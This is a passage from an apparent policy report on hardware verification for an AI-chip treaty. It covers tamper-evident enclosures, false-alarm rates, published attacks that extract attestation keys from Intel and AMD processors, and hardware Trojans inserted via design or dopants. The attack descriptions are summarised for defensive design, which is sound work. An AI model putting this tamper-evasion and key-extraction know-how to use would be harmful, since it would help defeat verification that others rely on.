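The simplest protection is a seal, such as a tape, wire or coating that changes irreversibly when someone opens the case. B's inspector records the seal's number and appearance, then checks that both still match at the next visit. A seal needs no power and can't disable a chip by mistake. But it protects only the joint it covers, so it won't reveal a hole drilled through the underside of the case. B also can't learn from the seal that someone has opened the case until the next visit.

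Seals have often done badly in independent assessments. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied the seals on New Jersey's voting machines and concluded in 2011 that the state's procedures for using them were not at all effective. He found that attackers can usually defeat such seals easily, and that the security they provide depends heavily on how officials apply and inspect them. Seals for nuclear monitoring have a better reputation, but Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs too.

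Petrie and Aarne still think seals could be useful, because A would struggle to defeat them on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without making a mistake. Enclosures that only reveal tampering should also be quicker to develop than ones that react to it, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Cankaya accepts seals in a low-trust system, but never as the only defence against tampering.

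### The mesh beneath it

Banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small computers that erase the keys if someone breaks in. Many of these modules have a conductive mesh around their electronics. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), and a drill that cuts or displaces a conductor changes the reading. Unlike a seal, a mesh can cover every side of the device and trigger an alarm during the attack.

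A could try to drill between the mesh's conductors, or repair a cut one before the circuit detects the change. It could also attack the circuit that reads the mesh. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes this weakness in commercial modules, where an attacker may be able to cut the alarm line or fake the signal that reports an intact mesh. These modules also run on batteries while disconnected, and the need to save power makes their measurements crude.

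### An enclosure that generates its own key

Immler's group worked on an alternative that needs no battery. Manufacturing makes each mesh slightly different, and a circuit can turn those differences into a cryptographic key. An object that works this way is called a physical unclonable function (PUF). The group described a PUF envelope in 2018, and the 2019 design applied the idea to covers made with ordinary flexible circuit boards.

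Each cover has 16 transmitting electrodes crossing 16 receiving ones, which gives 256 points where the circuit can measure capacitance. When the device powers on, it goes through these steps:

1. The circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the capacitances and calculates the key from them.
3. The key decrypts the device's software and secrets.
4. While the device runs, the circuit keeps measuring, and it erases the decrypted secrets if the readings change.

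The device doesn't store the key while it is off. If A drills through the cover during that time, the capacitances change and the circuit can no longer calculate the right key, so the secrets stay encrypted.

The researchers measured how much 115 covers varied. Each measuring point had about 5.2 bits of randomness, equivalent to 37 equally likely values. Allowing for temperature reduced this to 4.17 bits. An attacker who drilled a hole could use the undamaged points nearby to guess the lost values, which reduced the randomness to about 3.1 bits per lost value, or roughly nine equally likely values.

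If a hole ruined ten values, A would have about two billion combinations to try, few enough for a computer to test quickly. Forty ruined values would leave about 2 × 10^37 combinations, which is why the design is meant to force an attacker to make several holes. Guessing the values would be somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because the circuit must tolerate small measurement errors and would therefore accept a guess that was slightly off.

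Immler and colleagues took their measurements in constant conditions, unlike those in a data centre, and called the result "only a tiny step" towards secure enclosures without batteries. They also worried that attackers could repair covers made from standard parts. Petrie and Aarne add that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, and that A might read the key from the wiring as the circuit uses it. The designer would have to place that wiring where A couldn't reach it without destroying the PUF.

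### Radio waves inside the case

Wrapping a mesh around a large server is difficult, so Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, filled a metal case with radio waves instead. One antenna inside the case transmits a signal, and another receives it after it has bounced off the walls and components. A new object changes the reflections, so the system compares each measurement with one taken when the case was known to be intact.

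In an empty metal box, the researchers could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. They then tested a working server with fans, alternating its processors between idle and full load for ten days while a robot repeatedly lowered a 1 mm needle 40 mm through holes in the lid. Before the test, the system had spent a short period learning how much each radio frequency varied in normal use, and it ignored the 30 per cent that varied most.

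With expensive laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. Staat and colleagues set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in the data they had collected, so new data might have produced some.

The researchers tested only 117 of the 170 positions the robot could reach in the server, leaving out a region that the radio waves covered poorly. Areas close to the case walls were also hard to monitor, and the underside of the main circuit board would probably have been open to attack. More antennas might help. The researchers didn't test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less than a metal needle.

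A fan caused more trouble in a later experiment. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, used a much narrower band of frequencies, partly to avoid interfering with other radio users. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors that could change how the waves bounced, and adjusted it to cancel the effect of the fan:

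| Setup, with the fan running | False alarms, as a share of normal readings | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random panel settings, threshold chosen with the fan off | 83 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Random panel settings, threshold raised to allow for the fan | None | 77 per cent |
| Adjusted panel, threshold chosen with the fan off | 2.4 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Adjusted panel, threshold raised to allow for the fan | None | 23 per cent |

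The panel made a large difference, but the results are still far from what a treaty would need. At one reading per second, a 2.4 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day from a single server. Raising the threshold removes the false alarms but leaves nearly a quarter of the needles undetected.

The panel could also help against an attacker who practises on replicas. If A has an exact copy of the server, it can measure how a needle changes the radio signal and transmit a second signal that cancels the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found that this could hide the needle, but it worked much less well when the attacker didn't know the panel's setting. At the most favourable frequencies, the attacker then escaped detection less than 10 per cent of the time. The simulation assumed that the attacker could feed a signal straight into the receiver, which would be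 harder in practice.

### Making the sensors check one another

Each method has gaps, so designers combine them. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for laser light, radiation, temperature and sudden voltage changes, several of which could trigger a response independently. O'Gara and colleagues propose sensors that check and trigger one another. If an attacker disables the radio, for example, the mesh circuit would raise the alarm. The attacker would have to defeat the whole system at once and couldn't study each part separately.

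The rule for combining alarms matters as much as the number of sensors. If either the mesh or the radio can raise the alarm, A has to get past both, but their false alarms add up. If the alarm requires both to detect tampering, false alarms become much rarer, but more attacks go unnoticed. B might require both detections before destroying a chip, but send an inspector after either one.

Sensors around the case can also miss an attack that moves or replaces the components inside. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They suggest pairing components so that a chip will not work if someone has moved it to a different board or swapped its memory.

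### In the truck and during a power cut

The server is vulnerable on its way to A's data centre because it has no mains power and B's inspectors may not be with it. States have tampered with equipment in transit before. Staat and colleagues recount that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency could intercept equipment and add a backdoor that the recipient had almost no chance of finding.

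A battery can keep the sensors working, but it ages and works only within a limited temperature range. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the equipment throughout shipment, much as transport companies keep some goods refrigerated. A PUF enclosure can travel without power, because tampering changes the key and the device will fail to start when it arrives. But heat, cold and vibration could also change the key, so the makers would have to test how much of each the enclosure can take.

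Radio sensing works only while it has power. Staat and colleagues say the system must treat even a brief interruption as a possible break-in, because an attacker could have altered the monitor while it was off. If a power cut outlasts the backup batteries in 3,750 servers, B may have to re-examine all of them before trusting their reports again. A could cause such a power cut deliberately, to hide an attack on a few servers or to keep the inspectors busy.

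### What should an alarm trigger?

Once the server is running, a sensor may detect a drill. The response has to finish before A can stop it, and the right response depends on what B wants to prevent:

| Response | What A could still do | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys for signing records and decrypting secrets | Run unauthorised work without signed records | Inspect the server and install new keys |
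| Erase software or settings that the chip needs to start | Use the chip after obtaining a copy from elsewhere | Inspect the server and restore them |
| Destroy the chip's circuits | Nothing with that chip, if the response worked in time | Replace the chip |

Erasing keys is enough if B only needs to trust the records. But the chips still work afterward, so B also needs to notice that the server has stopped sending signals. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that any missing signal trigger an investigation.

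Erasing essential software goes further, but A would need only one copy of the software to restart every chip it had opened. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

Physical destruction doesn't have this weakness. In one method, capacitors store charge during normal operation and release it into the chip as a damaging surge of voltage. Engineers could add this to existing designs without changing the main chip. Another method uses antifuses, tiny links that permanently conduct once a high voltage is applied. A new chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses and work only if they were in the right pattern, so triggering them all would disable it. Some more experimental designs coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns intensely after a small electrical pulse. Others use acid or a material that expands when heated and shatters the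 silicon.

### Twenty-seven false alarms a day

One false alarm every ten years sounds very reliable for a single enclosure. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so 100,000 such enclosures would produce

100,000 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 27 false alarms a day.

If each enclosure holds eight $30,000 chips and every alarm destroys them, the owners would lose about $6.6 million a day. Over a year they would lose a tenth of their chips, worth $2.4 billion. Erasing keys instead of destroying chips would be far cheaper, but B would still have to inspect 27 servers a day or let A reset them unsupervised. A could also tamper with a few more servers each day and hope that inspectors dismiss the extra alarms as faults.

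Even the 3,750 servers in the 96-day training run would have about one false alarm a day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could interrupt training, and a run that uses all its chips together may have to pause each time one server drops out. For 100,000 enclosures to produce only one false alarm a month, each would have to average more than 8,000 years between false alarms.

Experiments so far can't show anything close to this reliability. Even if Staat and colleagues had fixed their threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be consistent with a true rate of one every three or four days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an enclosure has fewer than one false alarm in ten years, its makers would need about 30 years of operation without one. They could accumulate those 30 years in 11 days by running 1,000 enclosures at once, but such a short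 test would miss faults caused by ageing, summer heat or repairs.

### Heat, cables and repairs

An AI server is much harder to enclose than a security module, which can be a single card that draws little power. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them produce up to almost 10 kilowatts. According to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, the company's servers with eight of the newer B300 chips are eight rack units high with air cooling or four with liquid cooling. The server in Staat and colleagues' experiment was two units high and held two ordinary processors.

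The heat has to leave through the protective boundary. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this:

- A very thin enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well.
- Air could flow through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, while radio sensors monitor the shape of the foam.
- Coolant pipes could pass through the boundary, with a similar barrier inside them.
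- A closed loop of liquid could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no coolant crosses the boundary.

Data also has to cross the enclosure's boundary. If the enclosure surrounds only the processor, A can attach probes to the connection between the processor and its memory unless the chip encrypts that traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take computing work equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's capacity, although dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently. If the memory were also inside the enclosure, mainly the links between chips would need encryption, which would take about 3 per cent of capacity.

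Newer equipment may make it easier to resist physical tampering. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 central processors. A could no longer read that traffic just by tapping a cable. But the encryption keys are inside the chips, and A may be able to attack the chips directly.

Small enclosures have an advantage because they need repairs less often. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with one chip has a 5 per cent chance of needing a repair that year, compared with 34 per cent for eight chips and 98 per cent for a rack of 72. Whenever technicians open an enclosure, B must either watch them or accept that they could tamper with the other chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures. Using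 spares is simpler when all the chips connect through a central switch than when they form a grid in which each chip passes data to its neighbours, because a failed chip in a grid disrupts the traffic around it.

Larger enclosures need less adaptation to each kind of chip, and there are fewer of them to cause false alarms. But one successful break-in gives A access to more chips. Radio sensing suits equipment that needs repairs, because inspectors can open the case, watch the repair and record a new reference signal. They can't reopen and reseal a conventional mesh in the same way.

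In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne proposes extending the protected area to the whole data centre, with cameras and controlled access that third parties can verify. Technicians could then repair servers without opening a separate enclosure each time, but B would depend less on the hardware and more on whoever controls the building.

The materials may be only a small part of the cost. A $1,000 enclosure would add about 0.4 per cent to the price of the server's eight chips. O'Gara and colleagues also think the percentage increase may be small because AI chips are so expensive. Extra cooling, supervised repairs and chips lost to false alarms could cost much more than the enclosure over the server's life.

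### The inspector returns

Three months after the server arrives, one of B's inspectors selects it at random. The inspector compares the seal with the original record, looks for drill marks, and asks the security chip to sign a new random number. If the key came from a PUF, a correct signature also suggests that the enclosure is intact. The inspector can then check whether the server missed any "all OK" signals.

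Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the verifier sends the hardware a cryptographic question every few seconds. This would give A little time to modify the server between answers. The method fails if A has copied the key, so they suggest monitoring the supply chain and installing the equipment in front of inspectors.

The inspector can't see whether someone has altered the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. B could destructively examine a random sample of servers. If A had altered 10 per cent of its servers, examining 29 would give B a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered server, and would destroy about $7 million worth of chips. If A had altered only 1 per cent, B would need to examine 299 servers for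 the same chance, and the chips would cost about $72 million. Examining one of the eight chips in each server would cost an eighth as much, but could miss the alteration if A had changed only some of them.

### What does a FIPS certificate prove?

B might prefer an enclosure that an independent laboratory has tested. The main American standard, FIPS 140-3, covers devices that store and use cryptographic keys, and it defines four security levels. At Level 3, a device must detect someone opening its covers and erase its secrets. At Level 4, it must have a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and it must withstand attacks that use abnormal voltages or temperatures.

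Two products certified under the previous version of the standard show the difference between Levels 3 and 4. Amazon's Level 3 module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys when someone opens the cover. IBM's Level 4 module has voltage and temperature sensors and a mesh around the electronics.

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protections work. This secrecy may slow an ordinary attacker, but a state can buy several modules and take them apart.

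A certificate shows that a product passed a defined set of tests. It doesn't show whether the product would withstand RAND's OC5 team of 1,000 people working for several years, with methods that the testing laboratory may not know. It also doesn't apply to an AI server that uses the same type of mesh, because the cooling pipes and cable openings would be new. O'Gara and colleagues suggest writing a similar standard for AI hardware, including tests for leaks of secrets through power use or radio emissions.

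Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say the cost of defeating each additional one is hard to estimate. For a large training run, that cost matters more than whether A can open one enclosure. If each takes a team of specialists two days, opening 3,750 would occupy 75 teams for 100 days, longer than the run itself. A faster method would be a much greater threat, even if it took A years to develop.

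Replacing designs regularly could reduce the value of such a method. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for about three years and suggest that each generation fix the flaws of the last. Using several designs at once would also limit how many servers A could open with one technique.

### Have the development estimates held up?

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years, which meant between mid-2025 and early 2028. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. On that estimate, it would have been ready by November 2026 if work had begun at once.

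The shorter estimates have not come true. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that commercial AI chips still have no trustworthy or tamper-evident way to monitor their use, and that even the H100 can't keep a sealed log. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips as a proposed solution. A flexHEG prototype exists, but Petrie and Aarne describe it as measuring power use, which is a different problem from keeping A out of the case.

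The estimates assumed that someone would do the work, so the delay may be due more to a lack of funding and staff than to the engineering being impossible. Progress was always likely to be slow because so few people work on the technical side of verification. CNAS's upper estimate could still be right, but only if a working enclosure appears within about a year.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that has begun some of the missing testing. One team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it, including by physical tampering. Lucid Computing cites an assessment that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field. If the equipment withstands the attacks, that would be useful evidence that it can resist that team, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a state laboratory.

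## How have secure chips held up against attackers who possess them?

Outside testers have had few sealed AI servers to attack, but researchers have spent years attacking the security features inside commercial chips. They often work on machines they own and can take apart, as State A could with its own servers.

### A break-in for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. In the poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. With a stolen key, they could sign false reports about work that had no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that one false report passed at Intel's highest level of trust despite containing nonsensical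 data.

The attack affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line. On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine. They did not report extracting the key that an AMD chip uses to sign its own attestations.

Researchers undermined Nvidia's attestation without breaking its AI chips. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor. Once they had defeated that TEE, the researchers could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running AI work without protection. State B would therefore have to examine the main processors in State A's servers as carefully as the AI chips.

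TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and A has both. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. According to the Ritual engineer, the attack takes about 15 minutes. That budget fits RAND's lowest level of attacker, although it took experts to develop the method. They have since published the plans for their device, which makes the attack easier to repeat. Until someone tries to open a sealed AI server cheaply, estimates of what it would cost could be just as wrong.

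Two related attacks from the previous month, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already defeated protections on servers with an older type of memory.

### Attacks the makers never promised to stop

Neither company disputed the findings. Intel, in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gave the same reason for not planning a fix. A fully updated server can therefore still be vulnerable to a published attack.

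Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a company that rents servers from Google or Amazon, whose guards keep strangers away from the machines. But Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what these protections are supposed to guard against. His objection applies fully to a treaty, because the guards work for A.

B can't rely on the makers' own counts of security failures either. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, which covers 2023 to 2025, reports ten hardware flaws that outsiders found in AMD's newest platforms and no comparable ones in Intel's. The count leaves out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from observable traces of a chip's work. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes TEE.fail as one.

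Many users of the affected chips have changed their rules. Some blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their computer was. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further restrictions or added them.

The makers have also changed some products and policies:

- In August 2026 AMD, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, announced firmware updates for another flaw that requires physical access. It still called the attack out of scope, but provided the updates as an extra layer of defence.
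- Intel is developing signed statements of who owns a server. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, published a draft format in July. The statements would let a customer check that a server belongs to the cloud company it is paying.
- Intel (2026), in a technical paper revised in April, describes an optional mode that detects changes to data in memory. It would not stop an attacker who only reads the data. It also uses space that the memory normally needs for correcting errors, which makes the server less reliable.

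Sakurai's own proposal resembles Intel's ownership statements but also covers AMD and Arm processors, and it adds only about five milliseconds to a check on Intel machines. The proposal assumes that the attacker can't reach machines in the owner's buildings. Under a treaty, a signed statement that a server belongs to A would confirm only that A, the party B is worried about, holds the server.

### Attacks that leave the case closed

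TEE.fail requires A to open the server, which could break a seal, but two 2026 attacks on AMD processors don't require this. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, Fabricked, gives a malicious cloud operator full access to protected memory and can forge attestations. It requires no physical access, and its discoverers report that it always works.

The other attack defeated a system that AMD had designed to recover from firmware flaws. Each chip has a permanent secret called the root seed. When the chip starts, it passes the seed repeatedly through a one-way function, whose output is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The newer the firmware, the fewer times the chip repeats the function:

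root seed → … → secret for version 11 → secret for version 10 → …

Someone who steals the secret for version 10 can't use it to calculate the secret for version 11. If researchers find a flaw in version 10, B can require reports from version 11, which the thief can't forge. But anyone who obtains the root seed can calculate the secret for every version, including those AMD hasn't released yet.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's third-generation EPYC (Milan) server chips. They needed control of the server's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware, but no special equipment. The attack starts from a flaw in code permanently built into the chip. AMD published a security brief about that flaw. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had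 already disclosed.

The reply doesn't help B much. If A can forge reports for every firmware version, B can't tell whether A has installed an update. B would have to stop trusting attestations from any Milan chip.

The four attacks differ in whether a seal could reveal them and whether an update can fix the chips:

| Attack | Products | Must A have physical access? | Can an update fix existing chips? |
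|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Recent Intel and AMD server processors | Yes | Intel says its memory encryption can't be updated; AMD plans no fix |
| Root seed extraction | AMD Milan | No | Not the permanent startup code |
| Fabricked | AMD EPYC | No | Yes; AMD has issued updates |
| Firmware flaw announced in August 2026 | Several generations of AMD EPYC | Yes | Yes |

Extracting the root seed is the worst case for B, because A can leave the seal intact and AMD can't repair the chip's startup code, both at once. Many other flaws are less serious. For example, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists several flaws in one of its TEEs that the company handles through updates.

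Fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail would require new processors. This should be possible in principle, because an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack. But Intel has discontinued that design, partly because it affected performance, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even if a better processor appeared, A's existing servers would remain vulnerable until someone replaced their processors.

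### Why makers miss flaws, or accept them

Before these attacks became public, Baker and colleagues interviewed hardware security experts, and academics among them said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 of its hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, although it has also worked with outside reviewers. When Baker and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had no programme to reward people for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws, while the most capable attackers in RAND's classification can spend $1 billion on one operation.

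Another expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. The history of TEE.fail supports this. Intel's earlier design could protect 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, Intel adopted a weaker form of encryption for its servers. Most customers probably gained from the change, since they needed the memory and trusted their cloud provider. A treaty verifier would prefer stronger encryption even if it protected less memory, but would be a small customer compared with the AI industry.

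One interviewee described a laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its red teaming on hardware with published designs. Such designs are easier to study, and their makers tend to be more willing to change them. This favours separate verification devices over features inside AI chips, because states could publish the design of a simple monitor without asking Nvidia or Huawei to reveal how its best chip works.

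Baker and colleagues concluded that, without a major effort, security features in AI chips would probably have unfixable flaws. They allowed that existing features might be secure enough. The TEE.fail attack and the extraction of AMD's root seed have since made that less likely for the main processors alongside the AI chips.

### Phones and security modules

Phones are the best evidence that a manufacturer can learn to enforce restrictions on a device's owner. In the early and mid-2010s, people commonly "jailbroke" iPhones, bypassing the limits on what software the phones could run. By the time of the CNAS report in January 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose owners hadn't updated the operating system for several years.

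A treaty has to account for attacks that are not publicly known, because a state can develop or buy its own methods and has no reason to publish them. Phone security also depends on regular updates, so B would need a trustworthy way to check which version A had installed. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* notes that some phone TEEs, unlike those in servers, are meant to resist physical attacks, but that researchers have still attacked them. The improvement in phone security shows that years of investment can stop casual attackers.

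Dedicated security modules are more promising because they do very little besides protecting keys, which makes them easier to check. Experts in six of the 18 interviews by Baker and colleagues said such modules would improve security. Leading AI chips don't have them, and Nvidia's chips rely on an internal processor that also performs other functions.

TEE.fail gives some support for separating keys from ordinary computing. Sakurai explains that Intel keeps its attestation keys in the server's main memory, where this type of attack can reach them. AMD signs attestations on a separate security processor. But the Milan attack went through that processor's own startup code and firmware, so separation didn't protect the key from every attack.

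The modules themselves have a mixed record. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every security module they had obtained. This is probably too sweeping, since Petrie and Aarne found no public break of the four products with the highest American rating. But a high rating can be misleading. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security chip, and Sakurai notes that the attack didn't require physical access.

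A module also has a harder job under a treaty than in a bank, where it does the sensitive work itself, such as approving a payment. A treaty module would sign reports about work done on a different chip, so A could get even the best module to sign a false total by feeding it false information, without tampering with it or extracting its key.

### From one key to thousands of servers

A laboratory attack on one server does not prove that A could secretly do the same to thousands. Flashbots, which develops one of the affected blockchain systems, pointed out that the researchers had attacked a test version in a laboratory, not the system its customers use, and saw no need for changes. The Ritual engineer adds that an attacker at a major cloud company would have to get equipment past armed guards, install it on a working server and retrieve the results, and that several people would know about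 the plan.

A's guards would let the equipment in, so only part of this defence applies to a treaty. A would still need a team that kept quiet, and B might still have seals and cameras. How many servers the team had to attack would depend on what B accepted as evidence:

- If B accepts a report from any genuine chip, one stolen key can sign reports for as many imaginary servers as A likes.
- If B accepts reports only from chips on a register, A needs a key from each server whose reports it wants to forge. Sakurai explains that a stolen key remains tied to the identity of the chip it came from.
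- If all the servers share a secret, A needs to break into only one. Chuang and colleagues showed this with Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million, whose members all held the same master key. They obtained it by attacking a single member's computer.

A register therefore greatly increases the work, but not by enough on its own. If each server takes 15 minutes in total, attacking all 3,750 servers in the 96-day training run would take about 940 hours. Ten teams working around the clock could finish in four days, with equipment costing less than $10,000 in total. Even if each server took ten times as long, they would need about 40 days.

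Seals make stealing keys harder because A would have to open all 3,750 cases without leaving a mark. But A might steal the keys before B's inspectors attach the seals. The Ritual engineer describes a partial remedy for Intel servers, a factory reset that gives the processor a new identity and invalidates ownership statements for the old one. B's inspectors could watch the reset, register the new identity and seal the case immediately. This wouldn't help with a Milan chip if A already had its root seed, because the seed is permanent.

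Registers and seals protect reports better than they protect secrets, because a single break-in can reveal a confidential safety test that B has sent to every server. B could reduce the risk by sending each test to only a few servers.

A might need only minutes to defeat the chip's own protection, so if the server is in a sealed enclosure, A would spend nearly all its effort opening the enclosure. A software attack would avoid that work, and A could automate the attack and run it on every vulnerable server at once.

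## Can rival states trust the same electronics?

TEE.fail and similar attacks defeated chips that had left the factory intact. Someone could also compromise a chip before its owner receives it. Suppose States A and B agree to put the same small signing chip in every AI server. One of A's companies designs the chip, and a factory in a third country makes it. B needs to know that the factory followed the design and that the design has no backdoor, because a correctly made chip would include any backdoor in its design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists these as separate assumptions, along with a third, that nobody learned the chip's secret key while making it.

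### How small can a Trojan be?

A hardware Trojan often stays inactive until it receives a trigger, such as a rare combination of inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a machine that tries a billion numbers a second would take about 585 years to try every possible value.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examines which suppliers could insert a Trojan circuit. The circuit has to enter the chip during design, during manufacture, or in between, when engineers combine purchased components with their own. The white paper rates the danger at 10 out of 10 if suppliers at all these stages collude. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These numbers only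 rank the threats. A designer is more dangerous because it knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit by chance, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuitry that an inspector might see.

But a manufacturer can sometimes insert a Trojan without adding circuitry. Transistors contain small amounts of other elements, called dopants, that control how they conduct electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes Trojans made by changing the dopants in existing transistors, which left the wiring looking normal. According to Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*, the team said its Trojans could escape detailed optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", a sample known to be good. The researchers tested the method on the design of a random number generator that Intel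 used in its processors.

Random number generators are an attractive target because chips use them to make keys. If a Trojan left only 32 unpredictable bits in a 128-bit key, A would have about 4.3 billion keys to try, few enough for a computer to test quickly. A could then sign false records without opening the server.

Nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice when Becker and colleagues wrote, so their study is evidence only of what a manufacturer could do. Baker and colleagues cite later research suggesting that inspectors may be able to find even Trojans that use analogue components by removing and examining selected layers of a chip. To find a dopant Trojan, inspectors would need a method that can distinguish the dopants in individual transistors, because the wiring would look normal in pictures.

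### Comparing a chip with its design

Baker and colleagues outline how B could check hardware from a supplier it distrusts:

1. The designer discloses the design, or at least the parts that B relies on.
2. B selects finished chips at random.
3. Technicians remove each chip's layers one at a time and scan every layer with an electron microscope.
4. They compare the images with the disclosed layout, then check that the layout produces the disclosed circuit and nothing more.
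5. B searches the design and its software for backdoors and flaws, using mathematical proofs, test cases and teams of attackers.
6. If B finds a flaw, it installs a software fix, cancels the affected keys or stops relying on that hardware.

The microscope can show that the factory followed the design. B's confidence that the design itself contains no backdoors depends on a search for them, which is much harder to complete.

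The semiconductor industry already takes chips apart this way to investigate failures and settle disputes over intellectual property. But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and removing them destroys it, so B can examine only a sample from the production line.

Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning all the layers at once, using a separate copy of the chip for each. One full set of images would then destroy 100 chips, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. B would also learn less from each chip it destroys, because it would examine only one layer. Suppose 10 per cent of chips have a Trojan in the same layer. If B examines every layer of each chip, it needs 29 chips, worth $870,000, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If it examines one layer per chip and doesn't know which layer has the Trojan, it needs 29 chips for each of the 100 layers, or 2,900 chips worth $87 million.

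Destroying samples would cost far less if B had to trust only a separate monitoring chip. At $100 per chip, the same 2,900 samples would cost $290,000. B could also save time by scanning only the security module on an AI chip, but it would have to confirm that the module controls what it is supposed to and isn't a decoy.

Matching the layout to the circuit is itself a large task. B could repeat the automated process that turned the design into a layout, but Baker and colleagues report that this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Firmware is also difficult to check because it normally reports on its own integrity, and malicious firmware could report that nothing is wrong. B might also have to use a microscope to examine the memory that holds the chip's startup code.

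Chip companies may refuse to disclose their designs. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance if inspections would reveal the trade secrets of Nvidia or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly taken much of this information already, so disclosing it may do less harm, but this is unlikely to persuade the companies.

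### How many altered chips does A need?

Aarne and Petrie would start checking during production. The factory machines that make the guarantee processor in their flexHEG design might require an international official's permission to make anything except the approved chip. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Inspectors would then examine about one in 1,000 finished devices more thoroughly and take detailed images of at least some of those.

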